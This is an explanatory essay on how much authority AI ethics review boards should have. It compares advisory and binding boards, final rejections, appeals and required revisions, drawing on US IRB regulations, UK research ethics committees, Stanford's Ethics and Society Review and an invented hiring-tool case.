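# Binding Authority for AI Ethics Review Boards: Final Rejections, Required Revisions and Appeals

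## What an AI review board decides and how much power it can have

An AI review board is a group inside or attached to an organisation that examines AI projects for ethical and safety risks. Companies, universities and police forces have set up such boards, sometimes calling them ethics committees or ethics panels. Members tend to be engineers, lawyers, ethicists and people who know the field where the system will be used, and some boards include outsiders. The board reviews a project before launch, sometimes again afterwards, and gives the project team a verdict.

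Most designs for these boards borrow from medical research. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve covered research on human subjects before it starts; in the UK and many other countries, the equivalent is a research ethics committee (REC). Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, counted 11,913 registered IRBs. But an IRB protects the people who take part in a study. As *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out, it has no authority over harm to anyone else or over what others later do with the findings. Much of the harm that an AI product can do is of these two kinds.

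### What a team submits and what the board can answer

Researchers who go before an IRB submit a detailed protocol covering the number of subjects, the consent procedure and, in lay terms, the reasons for the methods. An AI board can ask for the same thing. It can also have the team present the project in person and answer questions. Ronald Sandler and John Basl of Northeastern University write in *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2019) that this may suit a board that mostly advises. For AI research, Jordan would have the form cover the team's expertise, the systems it will build, the people who will interact with them, expected risks and benefits, network access, conflicts of interest and any potential for dual use, meaning harmful as well as beneficial uses.

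At Purdue University in Indiana, for example, the Data Ethics Committee asks eighteen questions of staff who want to use an AI tool. Purdue's *Submitting ideas for AI use* pairs weak answers with strong ones. A weak answer on human oversight says that staff "oversee the AI". A strong one describes a "Send" button that stays disabled until a staff member has edited the draft and ticked a box, and says that supervisors audit a tenth of the sent emails every month. A strong answer can also admit a failure. In one model answer, staff tried ten times to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salary data, the safeguards failed twice, and the team fixed the problem before release. The committee depends heavily on such candour because, in its experience, most vendors make many claims and fail to provide evidence for them.

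The vocabulary of verdicts comes from medicine too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB review of research* (2020), an IRB may approve a study, require modifications before approving it, or disapprove it. The University of Rochester's *Deferred vs. Modifications to Secure Approval* sets out four options for its own boards:

- approve the study as submitted;
- approve it with required modifications;
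- defer it (or "table" it);
- disapprove it.

Research teams often confuse conditional approval with deferral, because both can come with a list of changes. When an IRB approves a study with conditions, its members need not review the study again at a later full meeting, according to the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal office that oversees these boards. A deferred study has no approval yet, and the team has to come back to the board. In either case, a required revision is a change that the team must make before the project gets approval or may continue.

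Advisory bodies choose from much the same list of decisions but can only recommend them. West Midlands Police, an English force, has an ethics committee for its data projects. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee can advise approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection, and it can ask for more information first. It can also review a project's results later and advise changes. The committee, now called a panel, did something close to deferral with an algorithm for estimating who might commit or suffer serious harm after a stalking case. Its members worried about false positives and false negatives and asked to see the project again after further development, according to the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*.

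### Blackman's proposal and the range of powers

Reid Blackman, a philosopher who advises companies on ethics, wrote about the choices a company faces in setting up an AI review board in an April 2021 *Harvard Business Review* article, "If Your Company Uses AI, It Needs an Institutional Review Board". The engineers' association IEEE published a summary three weeks later, *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*. According to the summary, a company should consult its board as early as possible, preferably before research or product development begins, because changes are cheap at that stage. It must also decide how much authority the board will have.

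According to the summary, medical IRBs are the benchmark because they have "ultimate authority", meaning that their rejections are final and researchers must make any changes they propose. A company can give its own board that much power or choose another arrangement, such as adding an appeals process. The summary's rule of thumb is that the more authority a board has, "the more effective it is likely to be at reducing risk". The only support given with it is a general statement that IRBs have proved effective at reducing ethical risks in American medicine.

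Two years earlier, Sandler and Basl had asked what authority a committee should have and described a longer scale. At the weak end, consulting the committee is optional and its findings are recommendations. A somewhat stronger committee might write a report on ethical concerns for developers to consider, or require the team to watch for problems as the work goes on. At the strong end, the team must go to the committee, which can prevent research or halt a product launch until the team has satisfactorily addressed the ethical issues.

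They recommend no single point on this scale. They suggest that the strongest powers may be appropriate only for sensitive projects with wide effects on the organisation or on society, and could be "overly burdensome and inefficient" elsewhere. This emphasis on the drawbacks of authority differs from Blackman's. A committee can also exist without a statute. Committees that oversee research on human embryonic stem cells, for example, grew out of guidelines from the US National Academies, with no federal mandate.

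### Four separate questions

Sandler and Basl's scale combines the question of whether a team must go to the board with the question of whether anyone must obey it. The medical benchmark in the Blackman summary combines two other questions. If nobody reconsiders a rejected proposal, that could mean that no executive can reverse the board, or that the board itself refuses to look again. An organisation can decide separately whether a team must submit its project, whether the organisation must follow the verdict, whether anyone can override it, and whether the team can get a second review.

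Review boards often require only some projects to be submitted. At Purdue University, staff need the committee's approval for AI uses that draw on university data or make decisions on people's behalf. The committee sorts requests by risk, answering those for lower-risk tools, such as a writing assistant, within five business days and holding riskier ones for a monthly meeting. West Midlands Police must send its ethics committee every data project that the force's executives have approved, though the 2019 terms let the chief constable withhold matters of national security, extremely serious crime or great urgency. Jordan proposes tiers for AI research. Teaching demonstrations on systems without a network connection would be exempt, the lowest-risk research would need only a notice to the board, and riskier work would need approval before it began. The most dangerous projects would also go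 to a federal committee.

An organisation may have to submit a project for review without having to follow the board's decision. A binding decision is one that the organisation must follow under its own rules, a contract or the law. An advisory board is one whose conclusions the organisation is free to ignore. The West Midlands committee combines compulsory review with advisory verdicts. Under the 2019 terms, the chief constable and the commissioner must "have regard to" its advice but need not follow it. If they depart from it, they tell the committee and ordinarily explain why. Such advice can still change a project. After panel members raised concerns, the force made its chatbot for non-emergency calls tell callers that they were not talking to a real person.

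A board can also get binding power from control over funding, without a rule that makes its verdicts binding. Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* describes a panel that reviews researchers' plans for limiting social harm. The researchers receive their funds once the plan is adequate. The article describes this as "more of a collaborative than a compliance model", but a team that wants the money still has to satisfy the panel. In other organisations, the power to veto projects sits with existing units, such as those for data protection and cybersecurity, rather than an AI board. Only one interviewee in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) cited an AI-specific body with formal authority. Some interviewees described cutting back their projects before involving the units that could veto them.

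An override is a decision by executives or directors to proceed against the board's decision. The idea hardly applies to an advisory board, because executives are already free to decline its advice. It matters a great deal for a binding board, whose rules can make overrides easy, hard or impossible. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) mentions a contract under which directors could override the board only by matching its voting majority. US officials, by contrast, may not approve research that an IRB has rejected. A final decision is a binding decision that nobody outside the board can reverse.

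That definition still allows the board to change its own decision. Reconsideration is when the same board reviews its decision again, while an appeal asks a different body to review it under set rules. Institutions do not always distinguish between the two. Purdue University tells staff that they can "appeal" a denial by sending more documents or explaining how they will change the project to meet the committee's concerns. This looks like reconsideration, since no other body appears in the process. An appeal also differs from an override. An executive may override a board simply to get the product released, whereas an appeal body has to follow its rules and may well agree with the board. Jordan's list of known hazards in research review includes the lack of a suitable appeal mechanism, which leads to frustrated investigators, deliberate rule-breaking and charges of unfairness.

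### One hiring tool before three boards

An invented case shows how the answers combine. A supermarket chain wants software to rank applicants for shop jobs. The project team has trained it on five years of the chain's own hiring decisions, and recruiters will phone the top 20% of applicants. The team tests the tool on 2,000 old applications and honestly reports that people with a gap of more than a year in their work history, most of whom are women, reach the top 20% half as often as everyone else. The team hopes to launch in October, before the Christmas hiring season.

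The board defers the project at its first meeting and asks whether a person reads the low-ranked applications. The team replies that nobody does. At the next meeting, the board rejects the tool. If its members had thought the fault was easy to repair, they could have approved the tool with two revisions, removing employment gaps from the ranking and having recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications.

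Suppose that the chain has one of three boards, with the same members, the same evidence and the same verdict.

| | Advisory board | Binding board with appeals | Board with final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the team submit the tool? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the chain follow the verdict? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can executives override it? | They are free to decline the advice | No | No |
| Can the team get a second look? | From the same board | From the same board or a separate panel | Only from the same board |

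If the board is advisory, the head of recruitment reads the rejection, decides that the chain cannot wait, and launches in October without breaking any company rule. If the chain has copied the West Midlands terms, the head of recruitment also tells the board why. A more cautious manager could have dropped the tool on the same advice.

With the binding board, the tool does not launch in October. The team then finds that several hundred of the test applications came from one store that had never hired anyone with an employment gap, and that the disparity nearly disappears when those applications are excluded. The team appeals to a panel of three people who had no part in the decision. Under the chain's rules, the panel can confirm the rejection, send the case back to the board, or approve the tool with revisions that the panel specifies. The tool stays off while the panel deliberates. If the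 panel accepts the team's argument, recruiters may be using the tool by January.

The board with final decisions also stops the launch, but the team cannot appeal to a panel. It can ask the board to reconsider in light of the new analysis, or it can build a different tool and submit that. If the board reconsiders and rejects the original tool again, the team cannot launch it, however good the analysis is.

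Nobody at the chain knows for certain whether the tool would have treated applicants unfairly. If it would have, the October launch is a wrongful approval, because the chain has allowed a project that it should have stopped or changed. An appeal panel can make the same mistake in January if the new analysis persuades it. If the one odd store does explain the disparity and the tool is otherwise sound, the board that holds to its rejection has made a wrongful rejection. It has stopped a project that the chain should have allowed, and only that board can reverse it.

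## Who can reverse a rejection in US medical research

A two-sentence federal rule makes an IRB's rejection final for university and hospital officials. The rule does not bind the IRB itself, and many institutions have written procedures for asking the board to reconsider.

### How an IRB rejects or stops a study

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the chair of an IRB, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, may approve certain minimal-risk studies without a meeting, but only the full board can reject a study. A majority of the board's members must attend the meeting, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. Approval requires the votes of a majority of those present, so a tied vote leaves the study unapproved.

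The board must send its decision to the investigator and the institution in writing. When it disapproves a study, it must also give its reasons and let the investigator respond, in person or in writing. The rule imposes neither duty when the board only requires modifications. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress created in 1974, recommended giving investigators reasons and a chance to respond in both cases (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 1978).

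Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, an IRB can also suspend or terminate its approval of a study that departs from the board's requirements or is linked to unexpected serious harm to subjects. The board must again give reasons, and it must promptly report its decision to the investigator, the institution's officials and the head of the federal department or agency.

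### Why officials can block a study but cannot rescue one

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, an institution's officials may review and reject research that an IRB has approved, but they may not approve research that the IRB has not approved. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices, and the Social Security Administration have rules with the same wording in their parts of the Code. A covered study therefore needs the IRB's approval, and the institution can also require its own. At Marywood University in Pennsylvania, for instance, the provost can halt a study in an urgent situation but cannot start one without the IRB's approval.

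This asymmetry exists because of conflicts of interest. The Commission reasoned that investigators always have a potential conflict, because they want knowledge as well as the welfare of their subjects, and concluded that people independent of the research must share the decision. The officials above an investigator may be no more independent. Universities employ the investigators and depend on grant revenue, as the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to reform IRBs, points out. A dean who approves a rejected study may bring in money for the university while the subjects bear the risk, whereas blocking an approved study gives up the money and exposes nobody to the experiment.

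Officials can also refuse a study for good reasons that an IRB is not allowed to consider, such as the long-range effects of the study's findings on public policy. The Commission wanted to keep those effects out of the IRB's review, but it accepted that an institution might weigh them when deciding whether to host the research.

Under the federal rule, officials can veto research that an IRB has approved but can't approve research that it has rejected. This risks extra wrongful rejections, but it prevents officials from overriding the IRB to wrongly approve a study that could harm its subjects.

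Protecting a board's rejections from management does not help if the board is too timid to reject a study. Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial whose lead investigator had a large financial interest in a company that stood to benefit. According to the Institute for Progress, the university had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy, licensed technology exclusively to the company and relied on it for research funding. The oversight bodies consisted mostly of internal faculty, and departures from the protocol went uncorrected. Protected rejections would not have helped much in this case, since the apparent problem was a failure to object. The institute uses the case to argue for boards outside the university.

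Other safeguards are meant to protect members from pressure. The Commission wanted them to serve fixed terms of at least a year and be removed only for good cause. At Washington University in St. Louis (2024), anyone who feels undue pressure to approve a protocol can report it to the IRB's executive chair or to a compliance hotline.

### Asking the same board again

Rejected proposals are sometimes reconsidered. Federal law gives the investigator a chance to respond to a rejection but does not specify what the board must do with the response. Institutions fill that gap with their own policies, which often call reconsideration an "appeal", as Purdue's does.

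Under Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on IRB Actions to Disapprove Research* (2020), an investigator appeals by writing to the IRB. If the board upholds its decision after reviewing the appeal, the decision is final, and the investigator cannot appeal to university or health system officials.

George Mason University's *Appeals of an IRB Decision* (2016) gives investigators 30 days to appeal. They can send a revised application, recent literature or letters of support, and the IRB invites them to its next possible meeting. The IRB then votes again. If it upholds its disapproval, investigators cannot appeal a second time.

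The University of Utah's *Appeal of IRB Decisions* lets investigators contest required revisions and findings of non-compliance as well as disapprovals and terminations. An appeal against a revision in an expedited review goes first to the reviewer who asked for it, then to the full board if the investigator is still unhappy. The reviewer or the board can drop the revision, ask for a different one or insist on the original. An investigator has 60 days to appeal a disapproval and may attend the meeting but must leave before the vote. A successful appeal allows the investigator to submit a new application, on conditions that the board sets, but does not approve the study. UMBC (2025), a university in Maryland, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign use nearly the same wording as Utah for what investigators can appeal and what officials cannot override.

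Middle Tennessee State University has the strictest policy. According to its *Appealing IRB Decision* page, all IRB actions "are final and cannot be appealed", and researchers must not contact university executives after a denial. But the same page directs researchers who still have a grievance to the IRB chair or the compliance office. It also overstates the law by claiming that federal regulations bar the administration from involvement in the IRB process, when officials may review and block what the board has approved. For research under the federal rules, the university's IRB must still let an investigator respond to a disapproval, but it does not seem to promise a second vote.

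These policies do not show how often boards change their minds, but one documented case shows that they can. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (Levine, Genel and colleagues, 2011) describes a national trial of oral insulin for children at high risk of type 1 diabetes. The coordinating centre's IRB and thirteen others had approved the trial. Members of the next IRB doubted that children who were not yet ill had a "condition" in the regulations' sense, and they worried that the sugar in a screening test would be dangerous. They planned to refer the study to a federal panel.

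The investigator appealed in writing and included a statement from the government institute funding the trial on what counted as a condition. She or he also noted that a child weighing 35 kg would swallow 61 grams of glucose in the test, compared with 64 grams in a medium orange drink from McDonald's. The board withdrew its plan and approved the study six months after the first submission. The board had stalled the approval rather than formally rejected the study, but the same people changed their position when they saw better evidence.

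At Johns Hopkins and Utah, then, a decision becomes "final" once the investigator has had a chance to ask for reconsideration, and the main effect of finality is that management cannot reverse the board. Arizona College's *Research Protocol Appeal of Determination Form* (2022) instead uses "FINAL" for the provost's determination when an investigator appeals the suspension or termination of a study. For federally covered research, this is hard to reconcile with the rule on officials, at least if the provost can restart a study whose approval the IRB has terminated.

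### What makes institutions obey

A dean cannot simply change these rules, because federal regulations bind the institution whenever certain federal agencies fund the research or the study is a clinical investigation of an FDA-regulated product. The FDA's rules also cover privately funded trials, so a drug company cannot avoid them by funding its own research. Federal protections do not apply to other research, as the federal summary *Regulatory Changes in ANPRM* noted when the government was considering extending them.

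The law gets much of its force from federal funding. An institution that wants federal funds for research on human subjects signs an agreement, called a Federalwide Assurance, in which it promises to comply and names the responsible IRB. According to SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on research protections, an institution had 30 days to certify IRB approval after the funding agency requested it, or the agency could return the proposal. The Public Health Service made independent review a condition of its support for clinical research in 1966, eight years before Congress required IRBs.

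Regulators can punish a whole institution for ignoring its IRB. Institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting serious or continuing non-compliance with an IRB's decisions to the Office for Human Research Protections. A university would presumably have to report a dean who let a rejected study go ahead. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency may also order a project to stop because of failings by an IRB, investigator, sponsor or institution, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Early termination of research*.

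Institutions fear these powers more when someone uses them. In 1978, the Commission noted that the government had not terminated any grant or contract for non-compliance since issuing its regulations four years earlier. But between 1998 and 2002, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke in 1999 and Johns Hopkins in 2001, according to the Institute for Progress. Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff. The institute complains that many of their boards now care more about paperwork than ethics.

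An AI review board that a company sets up voluntarily usually has none of this federal enforcement behind it, even if the company's policy copies the rule that officials may not approve what the board has rejected. If executives launch a product that the board rejected, they break a company rule that they may have the power to rewrite. They don't have to report the launch to a federal office, and no agency can suspend the company's other projects in response. If the project is also covered research, such as a clinical investigation of a medical device that uses AI, federal rules make the IRB's decision binding, but not the AI board's. A funder can supply some of the missing enforcement, as at Stanford, and a company can try to add more through contracts or its own constitution.

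### The due-process complaint

Critics object that the quality of a final decision depends on the board that makes it, and IRBs often disagree. Levine and colleagues cite a survey in which 81% of IRB chairs classed a single blood draw from a child's vein as minimal risk and 19% rated it higher. For an MRI scan without sedation, 48% chose minimal risk and 35% chose a minor increase over minimal risk. The Institute for Progress cites a review of 52 studies that found wide variation even when boards judged identical protocols. John Lantos, a critic of the system, has seen some IRBs approve a study while others reject it or ask for changes, and "there's no real recourse or appeals process when that happens", he says in *"Minimal risk" poses ethical issues to IRB, investigators*.

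Some critics object on constitutional grounds. *Falling Short of Fundamental Fairness*, an article in the *Creighton Law Review*, argues that the federal rules violate the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments because they give IRBs broad discretion without the basic procedural protections that courts commonly recognise. One objection to this argument is that a researcher who cannot run a study has not lost any constitutionally protected liberty. Carl Schneider, whose book on IRBs is the subject of The New Rambler's *Research Censorship on Campus*, argues that even minimal due process would require a way to challenge a board's decision.

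Jin Li, an education professor, sued Brown University in February 2011 after its IRB barred her from using some of her research data. She was studying Chinese American children and their parents, and the IRB had approved a payment of $600 to each family over three years. Li noticed that lower-income families were spending more time on the surveys and interviews, so she kept their payment at $600, set the others at $300 and put the new rates in the consent forms. When she asked the IRB to approve the change, it refused and barred her from using data from the $300 families unless she paid them the difference, which she said she could not afford.

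Li alleged that Brown had denied her any review of the board's actions, according to *Recent lawsuit suggests IRBs need a formal appeals process*. The IRB had an obvious reason to object, since families had taken part on terms it had never approved. But its choice of remedy affected years of data, and a second body might have found a milder one.

Virginia Commonwealth University had already built such a body after its own dispute. Two staff members, Monika Markowitz and Elizabeth Ripley, designed an appeals committee of at least six people, including IRB chairs, a patient advocate, a member from outside the university and one person chosen by the investigator. Members of the IRB that made the decision can't serve on the committee. According to *VCU office simplifies IRB appeal process*, the committee hears from the investigator and the original panel, then decides by majority vote with both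 out of the room. If it disagrees with the panel, the study goes to a different IRB for review and approval. This keeps the procedure within federal law, because the approval still comes from an IRB. Nobody had used the process two years after it began.

Other institutions use simpler ways to bring in new reviewers. At UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, a committee other than the one that made the decision hears the appeal and considers whether the investigator has offered any new information. Mid Michigan College appoints at least three reviewers acceptable to both sides. They re-examine the protocol and send their decision to the IRB, which has final authority.

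Lantos has proposed a further step, an "appellate IRB" that would give rejected applicants due process. Levine and colleagues recommend a national appeals system modelled on the federal courts. After exhausting local remedies, investigators could use it to argue, for example, that a board lacked the scientific knowledge to judge a study or had put the risk to children in the wrong category. The recommendations came from a 2008 conference organised by two societies of hormone specialists, so researchers with a stake in easier approval were well represented. Of the 55 participants who responded to the draft, 28 approved it, 25 abstained and 2 dissented; the dissenters' concerns included the proposed appeal process.

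The federal government considered a weaker version of the idea in 2011. Relias Media's *Common Rule makeover denotes research reform* lists a required appeal mechanism for researchers among the possible reforms. That December, clinical trial sponsors asked for the right to appeal IRB denials directly to HHS, FDAnews reported. Current federal rules on IRB review do not require an appeal process.

One narrow route to a federal decision already exists. If an IRB cannot approve a study of children under the ordinary categories but thinks the study could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, it can refer the study to HHS. The Secretary of HHS decides after outside experts and the public have commented. Levine and colleagues count 22 referrals between 1991 and 2010, of which 6 were approved, 4 were disapproved and 12 were withdrawn. In the more recent successful cases,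 the median wait for conditional approval was 10.2 months, and final approval took nearly eight more. Only the board can make the referral, so an investigator cannot use this route to get around a hostile board.

The Commission made the best-known official case against appeals. It held that an IRB should have the "final word at its institution" on whether research is ethically acceptable, and suggested using outside consultants for questions beyond a board's expertise. If an institution still wanted an appeals process, the Commission said, the appeals body should investigate only prejudice or unfairness, and should not review the protocol again or reverse the decision. The Commission also said that the federal office that oversees IRBs should not become a forum for questioning their judgments.

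That would help an investigator whose IRB was biased. An investigator whose IRB was fair-minded but wrong about the glucose in a screening test would gain little except another chance to persuade the same people. Research subjects may have even less recourse. The federal regulations do not cover how to resolve their grievances, as Kristen Underhill points out, and subjects injured by a study have little recourse in the courts. If only investigators could appeal rejections to an appellate IRB, a subject who thought a board had wrongly approved a study could not ask for a second hearing.

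## Required revisions and how they are enforced

Research ethics committees change far more studies than they stop, usually by withholding approval until the team revises its plans. The rules on final rejections therefore govern only a small share of their decisions.

### How often committees approve, revise and reject

In England, a committee that wants changes or more information before it decides gives a study a "provisional opinion". According to the Health Research Authority, which runs the committees, 70% of applications other than drug trials received one at first review in 2023/24, down from 73% the year before. Provisional opinions also went to 608 drug trials, of which committees later approved 574 (94%) and refused 27 (4%). These trials did not necessarily all have faults, because a committee can give a drug trial only a provisional opinion at first review. This rule lets the applicant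 receive the final decisions of the committee and the medicines regulator together.

In their first decisions in 2015, committees gave 71% of applications a provisional opinion, approved 19% with minor conditions, approved 5% without conditions and rejected 5% (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, 2016). They eventually approved 99.9% of the provisional group. In 2025, UK committees gave 3,990 studies a final opinion (Health Research Authority, *Research Ethics Committee review*, 2026), and 3,801 studies received a favourable one (Health Research Authority, *New report shows levels of public involvement in health and social care*, 2026). If the two counts cover the same studies, the approval rate was about 95%, which is similar to the 2015 results.

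Committees elsewhere differ in how often they ask for changes, but they also seldom reject protocols. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research* (Decullier, Lhéritier and Chapuis, 2005) examines 976 protocols that 25 French committees approved in 1994. The committees approved 31% of these without changes and demanded major revisions to 57%. They rejected only 16 other protocols, while investigators withdrew 48, perhaps in some cases because they expected rejection. In *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, Kudaibergenova and Jain (2026) counted 138 applications. The committee approved 55% at once, gave 43% provisional approval and rejected none.

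Many of these revisions have little to do with ethics. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a study of applications that were not approved at first review, 87% of which had problems such as missing information, procedural slips, spelling mistakes or forms that contradicted each other. The French revisions seem more substantial, since nearly half of the points committees raised concerned consent or the information given to patients.

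### Where a board's leverage comes from

A board that can reject a project can bargain over changes to it. Suppose the supermarket chain's hiring tool would save £200,000 a year, and the board wants recruiters to read a sample of low-ranked applications, which would cost £30,000 a year. If the board can only advise, the chain will pay for the reading only if it sees some benefit. If the board can reject the tool, the chain will pay even if it thinks the reading is pointless, because it would still save £170,000 a year. This works even if the board never rejects anything, as long as the team believes it would. A strong board and a timid one can therefore both have a rejection rate near zero.

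A board has leverage over a team only while the team needs something from it. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied what authors do after that point at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major AI conference. Its reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and authors reply while the reviewers can still change their scores. The researchers found 1,857 flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and traced 446 of them to later public versions. In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 (17%) had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details or adding a consent process. The researchers also read 25 review histories closely and found that authors often made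 concessions during the discussion and dropped them after the rejection.

The sample excludes papers that the conference accepted and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so flags in general may work better than these figures suggest. In most of the 25 histories, only one reviewer had raised the concern, and some authors may have thought that reviewer was wrong. But if the authors had been persuaded, it is hard to explain why they dropped their concessions. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. A company's board could similarly record its conditions and check that record whenever a rejected project returns under a new name.

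### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a panel that reviews proposals for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its founders describe its first year in *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021). Applicants attach a statement of the risks their work poses to society and what they will do about them. HAI picks the proposals it wants to fund on merit and passes those to the panel. At least two panel members read each one, and the panel then clears it or asks the team to respond. HAI holds the money until the review ends, so a team that has almost won its grant has a strong reason to cooperate.

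The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It sent back all 6 of the large grants and 10 of the 35 smaller seed grants, 3 of them more than once, and eventually supported all 41. It could have recommended against a grant, but Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* tells applicants that HAI's executive leadership will decide if a team and the panel cannot agree. The review was compulsory but the panel's verdict was only advisory, so its leverage came from delay and from the chance that HAI would follow a negative recommendation.

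Some of the resulting commitments affected the design of the technology. The panel asked a team building AI tutors whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and the team committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work made a weaker promise. In its statement, the team said it would take privacy seriously but gave no specifics. Its reply to the panel covered data protection but not what might happen once companies sold the technology. The team then promised to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although employers who buy such a sensor can ignore the papers.

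Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All of them were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if they had to. Of all respondents, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few respondents. *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%.

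The interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects suggest a smaller effect. Four named a concrete change they had made, including one engineer whose team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected one. Five saw no effect on their design, and another had already collected the data the panel asked about. After several rounds with the panel, one engineer said the last reply felt like "busy work".

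All of this is self-reported. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure anyone's attitudes before the review, and that a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of it. The survey also left out the six large grants, all of which the panel had sent back. Researchers who hope to apply again also have some reason to answer favourably. Above all, the study measured what researchers thought of the process and did not check whether they kept their promises.

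### Should the panel be able to reject?

Most survey respondents thought the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and none disagreed more than mildly. In the interviews, 11 researchers agreed to some extent, but 5 of them wanted rejection reserved for teams that refused to engage after several rounds. An earth scientist argued that investigators often aren't qualified to weigh the harms of their own work against its benefits, and that an expert body with power would protect investigators as well as the public.

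The doubters were mostly engineers. One feared that grants would come to depend on a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. Another thought that troubling consequences made a subject more important to study. A medical researcher pointed out that an IRB would be in serious trouble if it passed too many harmful experiments but the ESR would not, and wondered how much authority the ESR should then have. This is a fair objection, but a panel that only advises can always say that the funder made the decision, so the power to reject might also make it more accountable.

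The panel was divided. At least one member wanted to veto several projects, while the founders worried both about being heavy-handed and about giving the university only the appearance of ethical oversight.

### The programme since 2021

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that the ESR panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in research funds. The panel tells the funder when it thinks no feasible safeguard is enough for the risk, but the letter includes no count of these cases. The most common risks were bias, in 80% of projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61%.

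One project in the letter aimed to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, which could also help someone design a poison. The team offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged the team to do more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR, which then developed a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. The ESR's leverage may have prompted the initial discussions, but it does not explain why the researchers returned.

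The review is still compulsory. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call lists the panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria. HAI can easily drop a proposal that worries the panel, because 29 of the 272 competing teams won grants in the previous round, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026).

Follow-up looks weaker. In 2021 the founders planned to review each project's commitments every year through its grant report. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, with no mention of the ethics commitments.

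### From a written condition to a changed project

A required revision reduces risk only if several steps go right, and the first is wording it clearly. The Kyrgyz committee recommended that one protocol be "drawn up more efficiently and in line with good practices". No one could be certain whether a team had done that. Kudaibergenova and Jain also found that the committee's letters often omitted critical ethical problems. The Health Research Authority acknowledges that applicants in England have complained of unclear requests for information. For the hiring tool, "reduce bias" would be too vague. A better condition would tell the team to remove employment gaps from the ranking, rerun the test on the same 2,000 applications and report how often people with gaps reach the top 20%.

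The team then has to respond, and it may try to dismiss the risk. Early ESR statements often named a risk but called it unlikely, so the panel began to require a specific safeguard as part of the research design. Responding also takes time. In the French sample, the median time to approval was 16 days for protocols that needed no changes and 48 for those that needed major ones. English figures exclude some of this delay because the official count pauses while the team revises.

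In England, the chair or a subcommittee then usually checks the revisions that follow a provisional opinion, but nobody on the committee reviews a study again after approving it with minor conditions. Skipping the second review saves time on small corrections but is risky for anything important. Auditors who examined 21 UK committees between April and September 2026 noted lapses in the use of conditional approval and unclear records of who had reviewed what, but classed these problems as low-level (Health Research Authority, *HRA and Devolved Administrations Accreditation Scheme Report*, 2026). Committees mostly check documents, but an AI board could also ask to see the revised software run.

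The board loses most of its leverage once it releases the project, but the project may keep changing. English committees reviewed 6,181 substantial amendments to studies in 2023/24, compared with 2,445 new applications at full meetings. A hiring tool could change each time the chain retrains it on new data, so the board needs a rule for which changes require another review.

Monitoring is often the weakest step. In France in 1994, investigators had no duty to report on their progress, and 81% sent the committee no further information. In August 2024, the UK stopped requiring annual progress reports for studies with a final opinion, according to the NHS R&D Forum's *HRA Update* (2025). A final report is still due within a year of a clinical trial ending. The Health Research Authority uses it to help determine whether the research followed the committee's approval, but by then it is too late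 to protect anyone who took part.

Committees do better with conditions that outsiders can check. The Health Research Authority's *Making clinical trials public* explains that, since September 2013, UK committees have approved clinical trials on condition that they appear in a public registry within six weeks of recruiting their first participant. The authority audits the registries, and its *Make it Public campaign commitments continue* reports that 92% of approved trials had complied. Since 2020, the Medical Research Council, a UK public funder, has been able to add pressure by suspending a trial's funding until the researchers register it.

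Few conditions on an AI product are this visible. Nobody outside the supermarket chain can see whether recruiters read the low-ranked applications. The board would need access to the recruiters' logs and the power to have the tool switched off if they stopped reading those applications.

### Contesting a required revision

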